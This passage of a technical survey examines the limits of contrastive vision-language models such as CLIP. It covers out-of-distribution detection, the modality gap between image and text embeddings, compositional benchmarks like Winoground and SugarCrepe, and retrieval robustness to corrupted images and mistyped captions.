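The older sets have another weakness: most of their images are very unlike the listed classes. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, test near and far unfamiliar images separately. Near sets contain new classes that resemble the listed ones in content and style. For ImageNet, these are NINCO and SSB-hard, while the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROC (%) for CLIP ViT-B/16:

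| Listed classes | Near, MCM | Near, NegLabel | Far, MCM | Far, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| Satellite images, 19 land types | 71.9 | 65.9 | 86.8 | 98.5 |
| Textures, 23 kinds | 61.8 | 55.0 | 86.9 | 90.7 |

AUROC can thus be above 90% on far images and below 70% on near ones. For satellite and texture images, NegLabel helps with far images but does worse than MCM on near ones, and with textures it is barely better than guessing. This may be partly because its selection rule discards the words closest to the listed classes, which are the most likely to name a near class. CLIP also classifies satellite and texture images less accurately to begin with.

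### Comparison with image-only detectors

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, compared CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. They scored CLIP with a variant of MCM that adds as many prompts as there are listed classes. On the four usual test sets, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 87.8% for the best image-only method, MaxLogit on a ResNet-50.

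They also state CLIP's advantage formally. If D is a detector's performance,

D(image and text) ≥ min{ D(image only), D(text only) }

This inequality proves very little. Lee and colleagues themselves put the text-only performance near zero, since text alone carries almost no information about the image. The minimum is then also near zero, so any detector would satisfy the inequality. They then conclude that CLIP does at least as well as the image-only detector, but that would require a maximum instead of the minimum.

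Their measurements are better evidence, but whether CLIP outperforms an image-only classifier depends on the test images and on how the classifier's outputs are scored. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list results from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With the largest softmax probability as its score, the ResNet had an AUROC of 76.0% on near images and 85.2% on far ones. MCM with CLIP ViT-B/16 was worse on near images (68.9%) and better on far ones (91.3%). With SCALE, a newer scoring method, the same ResNet reached 81.4% and 96.5%, ahead of NegLabel on both.

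CLIP's main advantage is therefore that it works for any list of names without training. When labelled images are available, combining the two approaches may be better. COOkeD averages the class probabilities of zero-shot CLIP, an ordinary classifier and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. For satellite images, it achieved an AUROC of 92.5% on near images, compared with 71.9% for MCM.

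### Accuracy and training source

Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models with higher accuracy on ImageNet are better at detecting unfamiliar images, as long as the models share a training source. This makes sense because classification and MCM use the same cosines. If an image's cosine with the prompt for its true class isn't much higher than its cosines with the other prompts, the model is more likely to choose the wrong label, and the image's MCM score will also be low. The relation was weaker for ImageNet classifiers and unclear for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

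Classification accuracy predicts detection less well when the models being compared were trained on data from different sources. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's WIT data detected unfamiliar images better than LAION models on three of the test sets. For example, a ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-2B averaged 64% in classification and one trained on WIT averaged 59%, yet both had an AUROC of 85% over six unfamiliar sets, and the WIT model had the lower FPR@95 (57% against 64%).

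Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern for the same architecture with their own score. OpenAI's model had an average AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 90.8% for the LAION-2B model. The OpenAI model did better on SUN, Places and Textures, while the LAION model did slightly better on iNaturalist. Neither comparison shows why the WIT data helps.

### Image noise and prompt wording

Lee and colleagues also tested whether detection survives noise and blur. They applied each at increasing strength to both familiar and unfamiliar images and measured AUROC for CLIP ViT-B/16, reporting the results only in plots. AUROC stayed largely stable under Gaussian noise and most kinds of blur, but fell more noticeably under strong salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

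This test is easier than most real uses because it degrades both groups equally. If noise lowers every score by a similar amount, the ranking of the images barely changes and AUROC stays high. But a user who set the threshold on clean photos would then reject many noisy photos of listed classes.

Results are worse when only the images of listed classes change. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and harder images of those classes to ImageNet's photos, and left the images from outside the classes unchanged. Zero-shot CLIP's AUROC fell from 75.1% to 66.2% against NINCO and from 88.5% to 81.9% against iNaturalist. A detector that handles noise well in the first test may still mistake an unusual image of a listed class for one that belongs to none.

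Lee and colleagues tested the effect of wording by replacing class names with synonyms, paraphrasing the prompts and changing their sentence structure. The change in AUROC had a correlation of about −0.42 with the distance between the new prompts' text vectors and the originals, so prompts that moved further tended to do worse. However, distance explains only about 18% of the variation in AUROC change, and the correlation doesn't show how large the losses were.

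The choice among sensible prompts seems to matter moderately. Tu and colleagues tested seven sets of prompts, including several written by language models, and AUROC ranged from 83% to 86% for a ViT-B/16 and from 81% to 84% for a ResNet-50. FPR@95 varied more, from 54% to 63% for the ViT. Lee and colleagues describe prompts as a serious weakness, perhaps because they changed the wording deliberately, whereas all seven of Tu and colleagues' sets were reasonable attempts to describe the classes.

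Lee and colleagues also claim that detection is vulnerable to typing errors and malicious changes to the text. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they varied only the length and vocabulary of the added prompts. Those changes affected the results differently for different image sets.

A clearer failure came from adding a prompt that covers the whole list. When the listed classes were pet breeds, adding "a photo of a pet" as an unfamiliar label made detection considerably worse, and the same happened with foods, birds and dogs. This follows from Lee and colleagues' formula, although they call it counter-intuitive. Every familiar image fits the added prompt well, which increases the denominator and lowers the score of the images the detector should accept.

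## How image and text interact inside a contrastive model

In a contrastive model, the image and text encoders interact only through the cosine similarity between their output vectors. Some failures come from one of the encoders and others from limiting their interaction to this single score, and ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

### One score and its limits

The image encoder turns a photo into a single vector without using the caption, so it can't focus on the part of the photo that the caption mentions. Encoding images separately makes search fast, because a user can store an image's vector and compare it with any text later. But that vector has to capture whatever a future caption might describe, including who is doing what to whom.

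A contrastive model can use word order even though it gives each image-text pair a single score. The text encoder processes the whole sentence, so it can give "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" different vectors. If it added up one fixed vector per word, the two sentences would get the same score with every image. Researchers call a model that behaves almost this way a bag of words.

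A contrastive model can choose the correct caption even when the two captions have very similar text vectors. For a unit-length image vector x and caption vectors t₀ and t₁, the difference in score is x·(t₀ − t₁), which can be as large as the distance between the caption vectors. Two captions with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, and at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, a difference of only 0.03 gives one caption 95% of the probability. But the image vectors have to vary along the direction in which the captions differ.

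Loose coupling between image and text may help when one of them is missing. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained classifiers on images and text together and then removed the images at test time. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by an average of 4.7 points across 27 combinations of model and dataset. Models in which image and text interact more closely generally lost more. However, a smaller drop may only mean that a model made little use of the images to begin with.

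### The modality gap

Training rewards a model for bringing matching images and captions together, so one would expect the two kinds of vector to mix. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they occupy separate, narrow regions. They called this the modality gap and measured it as

gap = ‖ mean image vector − mean text vector ‖

For CLIP, the gap between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photos from MSCOCO. Because the individual vectors have length one, the squared gap equals the average cosine among images, plus the average among texts, minus twice the average between images and texts. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of roughly 0.5 within each of CLIP's encoders. A gap of 0.82 then implies an average cosine of about 0.16 between images and texts, so a random photo is much closer to another random photo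 than to a random caption.

The distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector does not measure how close matching pairs are. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a relative gap, which compares the distance between matching pairs with the spread of the vectors within each modality.

Almost all of the separation between image and text vectors lies along one direction. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) tested 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, and a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. A vector's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts perfectly. The image vectors also occupy a narrow region. *Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction out of 512 holds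 56–65% of the variance of CLIP ViT-B/16's image vectors on four variants of ImageNet. Its method doesn't subtract the mean first, and if these figures were computed the same way, much of that variance reflects the average image vector.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two inputs was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, which leaves a gap between their embeddings.

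However, initialisation can't be the whole cause. When Liang and colleagues aligned the encoders first, so that the gap started at 0.04, training at CLIP's final temperature widened it to 0.75. With ordinary initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

Training with the softmax loss does little to close a gap between image and text embeddings, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. If every caption's cosine with an image rises by 0.1, the probabilities don't change. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that when the embeddings start as two tight, distant clusters, training first shrinks each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one position on that line and all texts share another, the gradient along it vanishes, provided the softmax probabilities in the image-text matrix sum to one down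 the columns as well as across the rows. SigLIP's loss depends on the absolute level of the scores, but its learned bias could compensate, and Sharma and Saxena found the same separation in SigLIP.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders without text, using differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The encoders started from identical weights, so there was no initial gap, but at low temperatures their embeddings still moved apart. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also produced a gap within one modality and attributed it to the two-encoder loss.

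Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to captions that leave out most of what an image shows. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention, so matching pairs can't align perfectly, and training reduces the loss mainly by pushing mismatched pairs apart. They tested this with synthetic digits that varied in attributes such as color, size and thickness. The gap was smaller when captions named more attributes, and training with complete captions closed even a large initial gap. On real web images, removing half or three quarters of each caption made the gap larger.

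These findings are compatible because Mager and colleagues independently cropped each copy of a digit, rotated it and added noise, so their pairs also contained information that the two sides didn't share. Temperature matters in both accounts. When Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on shortened captions, the gap grew much more if they froze the temperature. Shorter captions make the right match less certain, and either a higher temperature or a wider gap can reflect that uncertainty. The most likely cause of the gap is therefore unshared information combined with a low temperature.

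### Does the gap do harm?

Across 98 contrastive models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap between image and text embeddings went with slightly better performance, but model size and other factors explained this. After they controlled for those factors, models with smaller gaps tended to perform better.

Moving the vectors of a trained model is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap between image and text vectors, and on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening it. These figures are the best of many shifts, so some of the gains may be luck. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, report benefits from reducing the gap, while *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to narrow it after training sometimes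 lowered performance.

Sharma and Saxena explain much of this disagreement by comparing several operations that are all called gap removal. They tested these on classification, ordinary retrieval (finding images for a text, or the reverse) and mixed retrieval, in which images and texts compete in one index. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy, mean recall and NDCG@10 (a score that rewards relevant results near the top).

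| Operation | Classification | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete it and rescale vectors to length one | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's whole mean | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

The gap clearly hurts mixed retrieval, where it sorts results by type before content. In classification, the effect of a fixed offset follows from the algebra. If v is the gap direction and c the size of the offset, then

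(x − c·v)·t = x·t − c·(v·t)

The last term adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each class, depending on where its prompt lies along v. In the experiments, it changed 27% of predictions, turning 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

Chowers and colleagues avoid this bias by shifting the text vectors only along directions in which the candidate texts don't differ. This leaves accuracy unchanged but makes predictions more stable. If noise e disturbs a text vector t, its squared distance from the image vector x changes by 2(t − x)·e + ‖e‖². The first term grows with the distance between text and image, so closing the gap reduces it. After the shift, predictions changed less often under random noise and coarse rounding of the vectors. Accuracy also rose on a visual question-answering task with reworded answers, although rewording violates the assumptions of their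 proof.

However, a smaller gap isn't enough to improve accuracy. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO with their xNCE loss, which also contrasts images with images and texts with texts. It reduced the gap and beat the standard loss in zero-shot classification on all four of their benchmarks. A higher temperature and an added penalty modelled on that of Fahim and colleagues did not beat the standard loss on all four.

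### Same words, different order

Tests of composition check whether a model knows how the parts of a scene fit together. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had experts collect 400 sets of two images and two captions, with both captions using the same words in a different order. In one set, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Suppose a model gives these cosines (invented figures):

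| | "Some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "A lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of plants around a bulb | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Photo of a bulb around plants | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The model gets the text score if it picks the right caption for both images. It does so here, since 0.30 is higher than 0.29 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. The image score requires it to pick the right image for both captions. The model fails because the image of the bulb around plants has the higher cosine similarity with both captions. It therefore also fails the group score, which requires both the text score and the image score.

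Random scores would pass the text test and the image test a quarter of the time each. They would pass the group test one sixth of the time, because the two correct pairings must both score higher than the two incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

| Model | How image and text meet | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | One cosine | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
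| FLAVA, contrastive | One cosine | 25.3 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| FLAVA, matching | Attention between image and text | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| VinVL | Attention between image and text | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Chance | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| People | – | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

CLIP's image score is far below chance because its errors are systematic. A model that always prefers the same image of a pair, whichever caption it is given, scores zero. Adding the similarities of the two right pairings and subtracting those of the two wrong ones cancels such preferences. In the example, this gives 0.64 − 0.62 = 0.02, so the model did pick up some of the difference in meaning. Winoground's scores therefore depend on whether a model's sensitivity to word order outweighs any general preference for one image or caption.

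CLIP did best when the swap changed the words' roles as well as their order, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Its text score on these 26 examples was 80.8%, compared with 22.8% when only verbs, adjectives or prepositions moved. Some of Winoground's difficulty has little to do with composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text.

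### Wrong captions that sound wrong

Experts have to write Winoground's examples by hand, so larger tests use automatically generated wrong captions. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, swaps or shuffles the words of a correct caption. For a photo of a horse eating grass, the wrong caption may be "the grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the photo.

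Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* how serious this flaw is. They used two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, and picked the higher-rated caption. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, this beat all 17 CLIP models they tested.

SugarCrepe removes the shortcut in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes wrong captions that are fluent and plausible, by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation.
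2. People check each one against the image and discard any that happen to be true.
3. An algorithm balances the rest. It sorts the examples by how much more plausible and grammatical the right caption is than the wrong one, then matches each group with its mirror image. If 90 examples favor the right caption by some margin and 30 favor the wrong one by the same margin, it keeps 30 of each.

The text-only models then scored 49–50%, which is chance. These are the results from 2023 for four of the CLIP models, in percent:

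| Change to the caption | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-bigG/14 | DataComp small, ViT-B/32 | DataComp xlarge, ViT-L/14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 94.1 | 96.7 | 56.9 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Replace attribute | 79.2 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 84.5 | 99 |
| Replace relation | 65.2 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 97 |
| Swap objects | 60.2 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 99 |
| Swap attributes | 62.3 | 74.9 | 50.0 | 66.8 | 100 |
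| Add object | 78.3 | 92.2 | 53.9 | 91.0 | 99 |
| Add attribute | 71.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 | 85.0 | 99 |

The larger models almost always detect a wrong object, but often fail when the correct objects are swapped. There are only 246 object swaps, so each figure in that row has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the ranking of the larger models is uncertain.

Balancing removes only the clues that the two text-only models detect, and the "add" captions probably keep another clue, their length. Adding an object or attribute usually makes a caption longer, so always choosing the shorter caption should solve most of the "add" items. These items make up 37% of the test.

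SugarCrepe++, which Dumpala and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs each image with two differently worded correct captions and one wrong one. To pass, a model must score both correct captions above the wrong one, which random scoring would do a third of the time. This catches models that react to changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. A text-only version checks whether the text encoder places the two correct captions closer to each other than to the wrong one. This version tests the text encoder alone, whereas Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe test the joint score and so can't show which encoder caused an error.

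### When written words contradict the image

An image can contain text that names the wrong object. OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod after someone attached a paper note reading "iPod". As an example with invented figures, suppose the image's cosine similarity is 0.28 with the label "apple" and 0.20 with "iPod", and adding the note changes these to 0.26 and 0.30. If these are the only two labels and the similarities are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, "iPod" then gets 98% of the probability.

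Sticking a note with the wrong word on an object isolates the image encoder, because the prompts and their vectors stay the same. Web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so contrastive training probably rewards an encoder for recognising them. The note also covers part of the object, so a fair test compares it with a blank note of the same size to separate the effect of the word from that of the covering. Counting how often the prediction switches to the written word also helps, because a fall in accuracy alone could come from other mistakes.

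### Data, loss or compression?

Researchers disagree about why contrastive models are weak at composition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues emphasise the loss. The wrong captions in a training batch nearly always contain different words from the right one, so a model can match images to words and ignore their order. Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds reordered captions to the batch as extra wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues retested this approach with a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on MSCOCO:

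| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on rule-made swaps (%) | Accuracy on SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| With swapped captions as wrong answers | 94.5 | 76.2 |

Most of the apparent progress came from learning to recognise badly formed captions. But this doesn't refute the explanation based on the loss, because the wrong captions used in training had the same flaws as those in the old tests. Training with plausible wrong captions might help more.

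The same table gives some support to the view that training data matter. Ordinary fine-tuning on MSCOCO's human-written captions raised the SugarCrepe score by 7.6 points, more than the 5.4 that the swapped captions added. SugarCrepe also uses MSCOCO images, though, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. In a cleaner experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on synthetic digits and changed which property every caption mentioned. Each model became biased toward that property. Web captions nearly always name the main object and often omit its attributes, which would explain why CLIP handles objects best. However, existing models with a weaker bias toward objects did not tend to recognize attributes better.

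More data of the same kind isn't enough. Accuracy rose by 39 points on replaced objects but only 14 on swapped ones between DataComp's smallest training set and its largest, even though the model was also larger.

A third explanation is that one vector can't hold enough detail about a scene or sentence. The best evidence concerns images. Chew and colleagues broke CLIP's image vectors into weighted concepts. "Dog" was among the top concepts when a dog was in the middle of the photo, but not when it was near the edge. Drawing a red mark around the dog brought the concept back weakly. NegCLIP didn't solve this problem, recognising only 22.6% of the off-center combinations, compared with 31.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

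The evidence is weaker for sentences. CLIP does worse on Winoground's longer captions, with a correlation of −0.22 between length and group score, as one would expect if long sentences lose detail in a single vector. But the correlation is almost the same for VinVL (−0.20), which compares image and text in detail instead of reducing each to one vector. The two versions of FLAVA offer a closer comparison because they share their training data. Letting image and text interact raised the group score from 9.0% to 14.3%, which is still below chance. Compression therefore probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but removing it did not by itself produce a model that handles word order correctly.

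## Retrieval with perturbed images and queries

In text-to-image retrieval, the model ranks a collection of photos, called the gallery, by how well they match a query phrase. In image-to-text retrieval, the query is a photo and the gallery contains captions. The ranking uses the same cosine similarities as zero-shot classification, but a perturbation that leaves the class label unchanged can still lower the correct item's rank.

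### Recall@K and competition within a gallery

The standard measure is

Recall@K = queries with a correct item among the first K results / all queries

Suppose the query is a photo of a dog catching a frisbee on a beach, and the gallery has five captions (invented cosines):

| Caption | Clean photo | Blurred photo |
|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee on a beach (correct) | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| A dog runs along a beach | 0.31 | 0.29 |
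| A dog catches a ball in a park | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| A man throws a frisbee | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| A cat sleeps on a sofa | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Blur moves the correct caption from first place to third, so the query fails Recall@1 but still passes Recall@3. If the photo's cosine with "a photo of a dog" fell from 0.26 to 0.24 and its cosine with "a photo of a cat" stayed at 0.18, a classifier would still answer "dog". Before the blur, "dog" led "cat" by 0.08, while the correct caption led the next caption by only 0.01.

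Larger galleries contain more close competitors. Suppose each wrong item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the correct one, independently of the others. The correct item then loses first place about 10% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 photos, the usual test size for Flickr30K, and 39% of the time in a gallery of 5,000, the usual size for MSCOCO. *SPARC* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks the right photo first for 58.9% of Flickr30K captions but only 30.5% of MSCOCO captions. When the model ranks captions for a given photo instead, the figures rise to 79.3% and 50.1%, partly because each photo has five correct captions and any of them counts.

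Recall also counts some reasonable answers as errors. Only the photo an annotator wrote the caption for counts as correct, even if the caption, such as "a man in a blue shirt", also describes a dozen others.

Tu and colleagues found that, on clean images, CLIP models with higher classification accuracy are generally better at retrieval too. The exceptions were four ConvNeXt models trained with little random cropping. With so few models, all of one design, it's unclear whether the cropping is responsible.

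Damaging a query can affect retrieval and classification differently. Mao and colleagues selected queries for which CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked a correct item first and a simple classifier could identify the category from the query's vector. They then masked half of each photo or deleted half of the words in each caption.

| Queries | Selected | Category still readable | Readable, but correct match lost |
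|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K photos | 700 | 490 | 155 (22%) |
| Flickr30K captions | 2,500 | 1,800 | 662 (26%) |
| MSCOCO photos | 1,250 | 900 | 359 (29%) |
| MSCOCO captions | 6,000 | 3,900 | 1,869 (31%) |

Among the queries whose category remained readable, 32% to 48% lost their match. In a related test that masked only the context around an object, the query's similarity to the correct item fell more than its similarity to the strongest wrong one, as in the frisbee example. The table doesn't count queries whose category became unreadable but whose match survived, so it shows that retrieval can fail without classification failing, but not which usually fails first.

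### The benchmark of Qiu and colleagues

Most later tests of perturbed retrieval derive from *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024). The benchmark covers 12 models and five tasks, including captioning and image generation. Its retrieval tests use five of the models.

The 17 image perturbations are ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, speckle noise, and a style transfer that disrupts shape and texture. Each has five severities, which gives 85 conditions. The 16 text perturbations work at three levels:

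- **Characters:** six kinds of typing or scanning error, such as "bowk" for "bowl"
- **Words:** five edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, deleting it or swapping it with another
- **Sentences:** formal, casual, passive and active rewrites, and translation into another language and back

The character and word edits have five severities each and the sentence edits have one, for a total of 60 text conditions.

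Qiu and colleagues summarise the damage with the MultiModal Impact score (MMI), the relative loss of performance:

MMI = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

For retrieval, the score is the sum of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 in both directions, so the maximum is 600. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 394.5 on clean MSCOCO and 294.6 under zoom blur, an MMI of 25%. The average losses over all perturbations were:

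| Model | Flickr30K, images perturbed | Flickr30K, text perturbed | MSCOCO, images perturbed | MSCOCO, text perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3% | 5.9% | 14.7% | 11.9% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2% | 11.0% | 22.1% | 9.3% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 4.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 21.7% | 11.8% | 19.3% | 11.6% |

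TCL, ALBEF and ViLT relate image and text in more detail than a single cosine similarity does. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to perturbed images than to perturbed text. This holds for every row of their results except zero-shot CLIP, whose performance fell more when the text was perturbed on both datasets.

The comparison between images and text is also uneven. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to check that each edited caption still resembled the original, and discarded the caption if it still failed after up to 100 tries. The images had no comparable filter, so the harshest text edits may be missing while the harshest image corruptions remain.

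Zoom blur did the most harm overall. It cut ALBEF's MSCOCO score by 44%, while brightness changes and frosted-glass blur lowered it by about 2%. For zero-shot CLIP on Flickr30K, however, style transfer did slightly more harm than zoom blur (a 16% drop compared with 14%).

Among text edits, those that changed characters reduced retrieval performance the most. Keyboard errors reduced zero-shot CLIP's performance on Flickr30K by 19%, while rewriting captions in a formal style reduced it by 0.4%. This is probably because CLIP's text encoder treats common words as single units but splits misspelled words into unfamiliar fragments. Swapping words reduced performance by only 6%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because CLIP makes little use of word order.

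BLIP, a model also trained to write captions, had the lowest losses under text edits (3.9% and 6.6%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that this generative training helps. But under image perturbations on Flickr30K, BLIP lost 9.2%, more than zero-shot CLIP, so their suggestion fits only the text results.

The size of the MMI also depends on which recall measure is used to calculate it. In Mao and colleagues' tests on perturbed Flickr30K photos, CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 27% of its Recall@1 but only 17% of the sum of its three recalls. When a correct item drops from first place to fourth, it lowers Recall@1 but not the other two. Qiu and colleagues' percentages therefore understate the loss for a user who looks only at the first result.

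### Training the text encoder to withstand typing errors

Most work on robust encoders concerns images. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, which applies a similar idea to text. During fine-tuning, LEAF searches for character changes that move a caption's vector a long way, then trains the encoder to bring the changed caption's vector back toward the original. These encoders have higher recall than standard CLIP when an attacker chooses which characters to change. This is a worst-case test, so its figures are not comparable with those for the random typing errors above.

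Such training may reduce accuracy on clean data, because two captions can differ by a single letter. "A cat on a mat" and "a bat on a mat" should match different photos, but an encoder that ignores every single-letter change can't separate them. Hardening the image encoder as well reduces clean accuracy further. Any comparison of text encoders should therefore report clean recall alongside recall under attack.

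### Incomplete queries

Mao and colleagues reuse the 85 image and 60 text conditions, but perturb only the query and keep the gallery clean. This is closer to real search, where a user might search a stored collection with a blurry photo or mistyped phrase. Qiu and colleagues use the perturbed images as queries in image-to-text retrieval and as the gallery in text-to-image retrieval. Mao and colleagues also weight every condition equally, so their text average mostly reflects typing errors, since half of the text conditions are character errors and only five of the 60 are sentence rewrites.

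They add a test of missing information. A gray rectangle covers 25%, 50% or 75% of the photo, or the same share of words disappears from the caption. Here is Recall@1 on Flickr30K for two unmodified encoders of similar design, in percent:

| Missing | CLIP, center of photo masked | SigLIP 2, center masked | CLIP, words deleted | SigLIP 2, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54.1 | 56.9 | 41.2 | 55.1 |
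| 50% | 36.7 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
| 75% | 17.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

SigLIP 2 is slightly better than CLIP when a quarter of the photo is missing and much worse when three quarters are. A test at only one severity would have missed this reversal. With captions, SigLIP 2 stays ahead throughout.

The lowest figures are weak evidence about the encoders, though. Deleting three quarters of the words in "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" leaves only two, and no system could reliably pick one photo out of 1,000 from "metal apples". Word deletion measures lost information as well as lost robustness, and comparing the models with people on the same queries would help to separate the two.

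SPARC itself is a small network that adjusts the query's vector after a frozen encoder has produced it. Mao and colleagues trained it on Flickr30K or MSCOCO to move the vectors of incomplete queries toward those of complete ones. The table gives Recall@1 with CLIP ViT-B/32, in percent:

| Test | Clean, CLIP | Clean, SPARC | Perturbed, CLIP | Perturbed, SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, photo queries | 79.3 | 80.4 | 57.8 | 68.1 |
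| Flickr30K, caption queries | 58.9 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 50.3 |
| MSCOCO, photo queries | 50.1 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 45.1 |
| MSCOCO, caption queries | 30.5 | 38.8 | 20.2 | 28.4 |

With photo queries, SPARC helps much more under perturbation than on clean data, so it improves robustness. But RVSE, an earlier method that trains on altered images and captions, reached 68.0% on perturbed Flickr30K photos, nearly the same as SPARC.

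With MSCOCO captions, SPARC gains 8.3 points on both clean and perturbed queries, so both systems lose the same 10.4 points when the captions are perturbed. The relative loss falls from 34% to 27% only because SPARC starts from a higher clean score. A method can therefore improve its MMI just by learning the dataset better.

### Shifts in the gallery and in two-part queries

A search engine may also have to search a collection unlike its training data. Li, Yang and Peng (2025) built 20 benchmarks in *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval*. Some artificially corrupt the query, and others take both the queries and the gallery from a new source.

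The corruption tests repeat Qiu and colleagues' main result. A BLIP model fine-tuned on MSCOCO averaged 45.0% Recall@1 on corrupted photo queries, but scored 8.4% under zoom blur and 68.0% under frosted-glass blur.

Scores are harder to interpret when both the queries and the gallery change. A pre-trained BLIP model had a Recall@1 of 88.2% on Nocaps photo queries showing familiar kinds of object and 81.9% on those showing unfamiliar kinds. The two groups also have different galleries, and a gallery of similar photos is harder to search regardless of what the model knows about them. The test has no clean version against which to measure a drop in recall.

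In composed image retrieval, the query is a reference image plus a text that describes a change, such as a photo of a dress with "the same, but with long sleeves". Li and colleagues perturbed both parts at once. These are the Recall@10 scores of BLIP-2 on a fashion dataset, in percent:

| Image corruption | Character errors | Word edits | Sentence rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.7 | 28.1 | 41.3 |
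| Blur | 23.1 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Weather | 24.3 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Digital | 28.9 | 34.2 | 46.7 |

The type of text error matters far more than the type of image corruption. Averaged over the rows, performance is 18 points lower with character errors than with sentence rewrites, while the best and worst image corruptions differ by less than six points. The text carries information missing from the reference image, so the model can't recover it when the text is corrupted. However, each cell uses only one representative corruption and one representative edit, so other choices could change these gaps.

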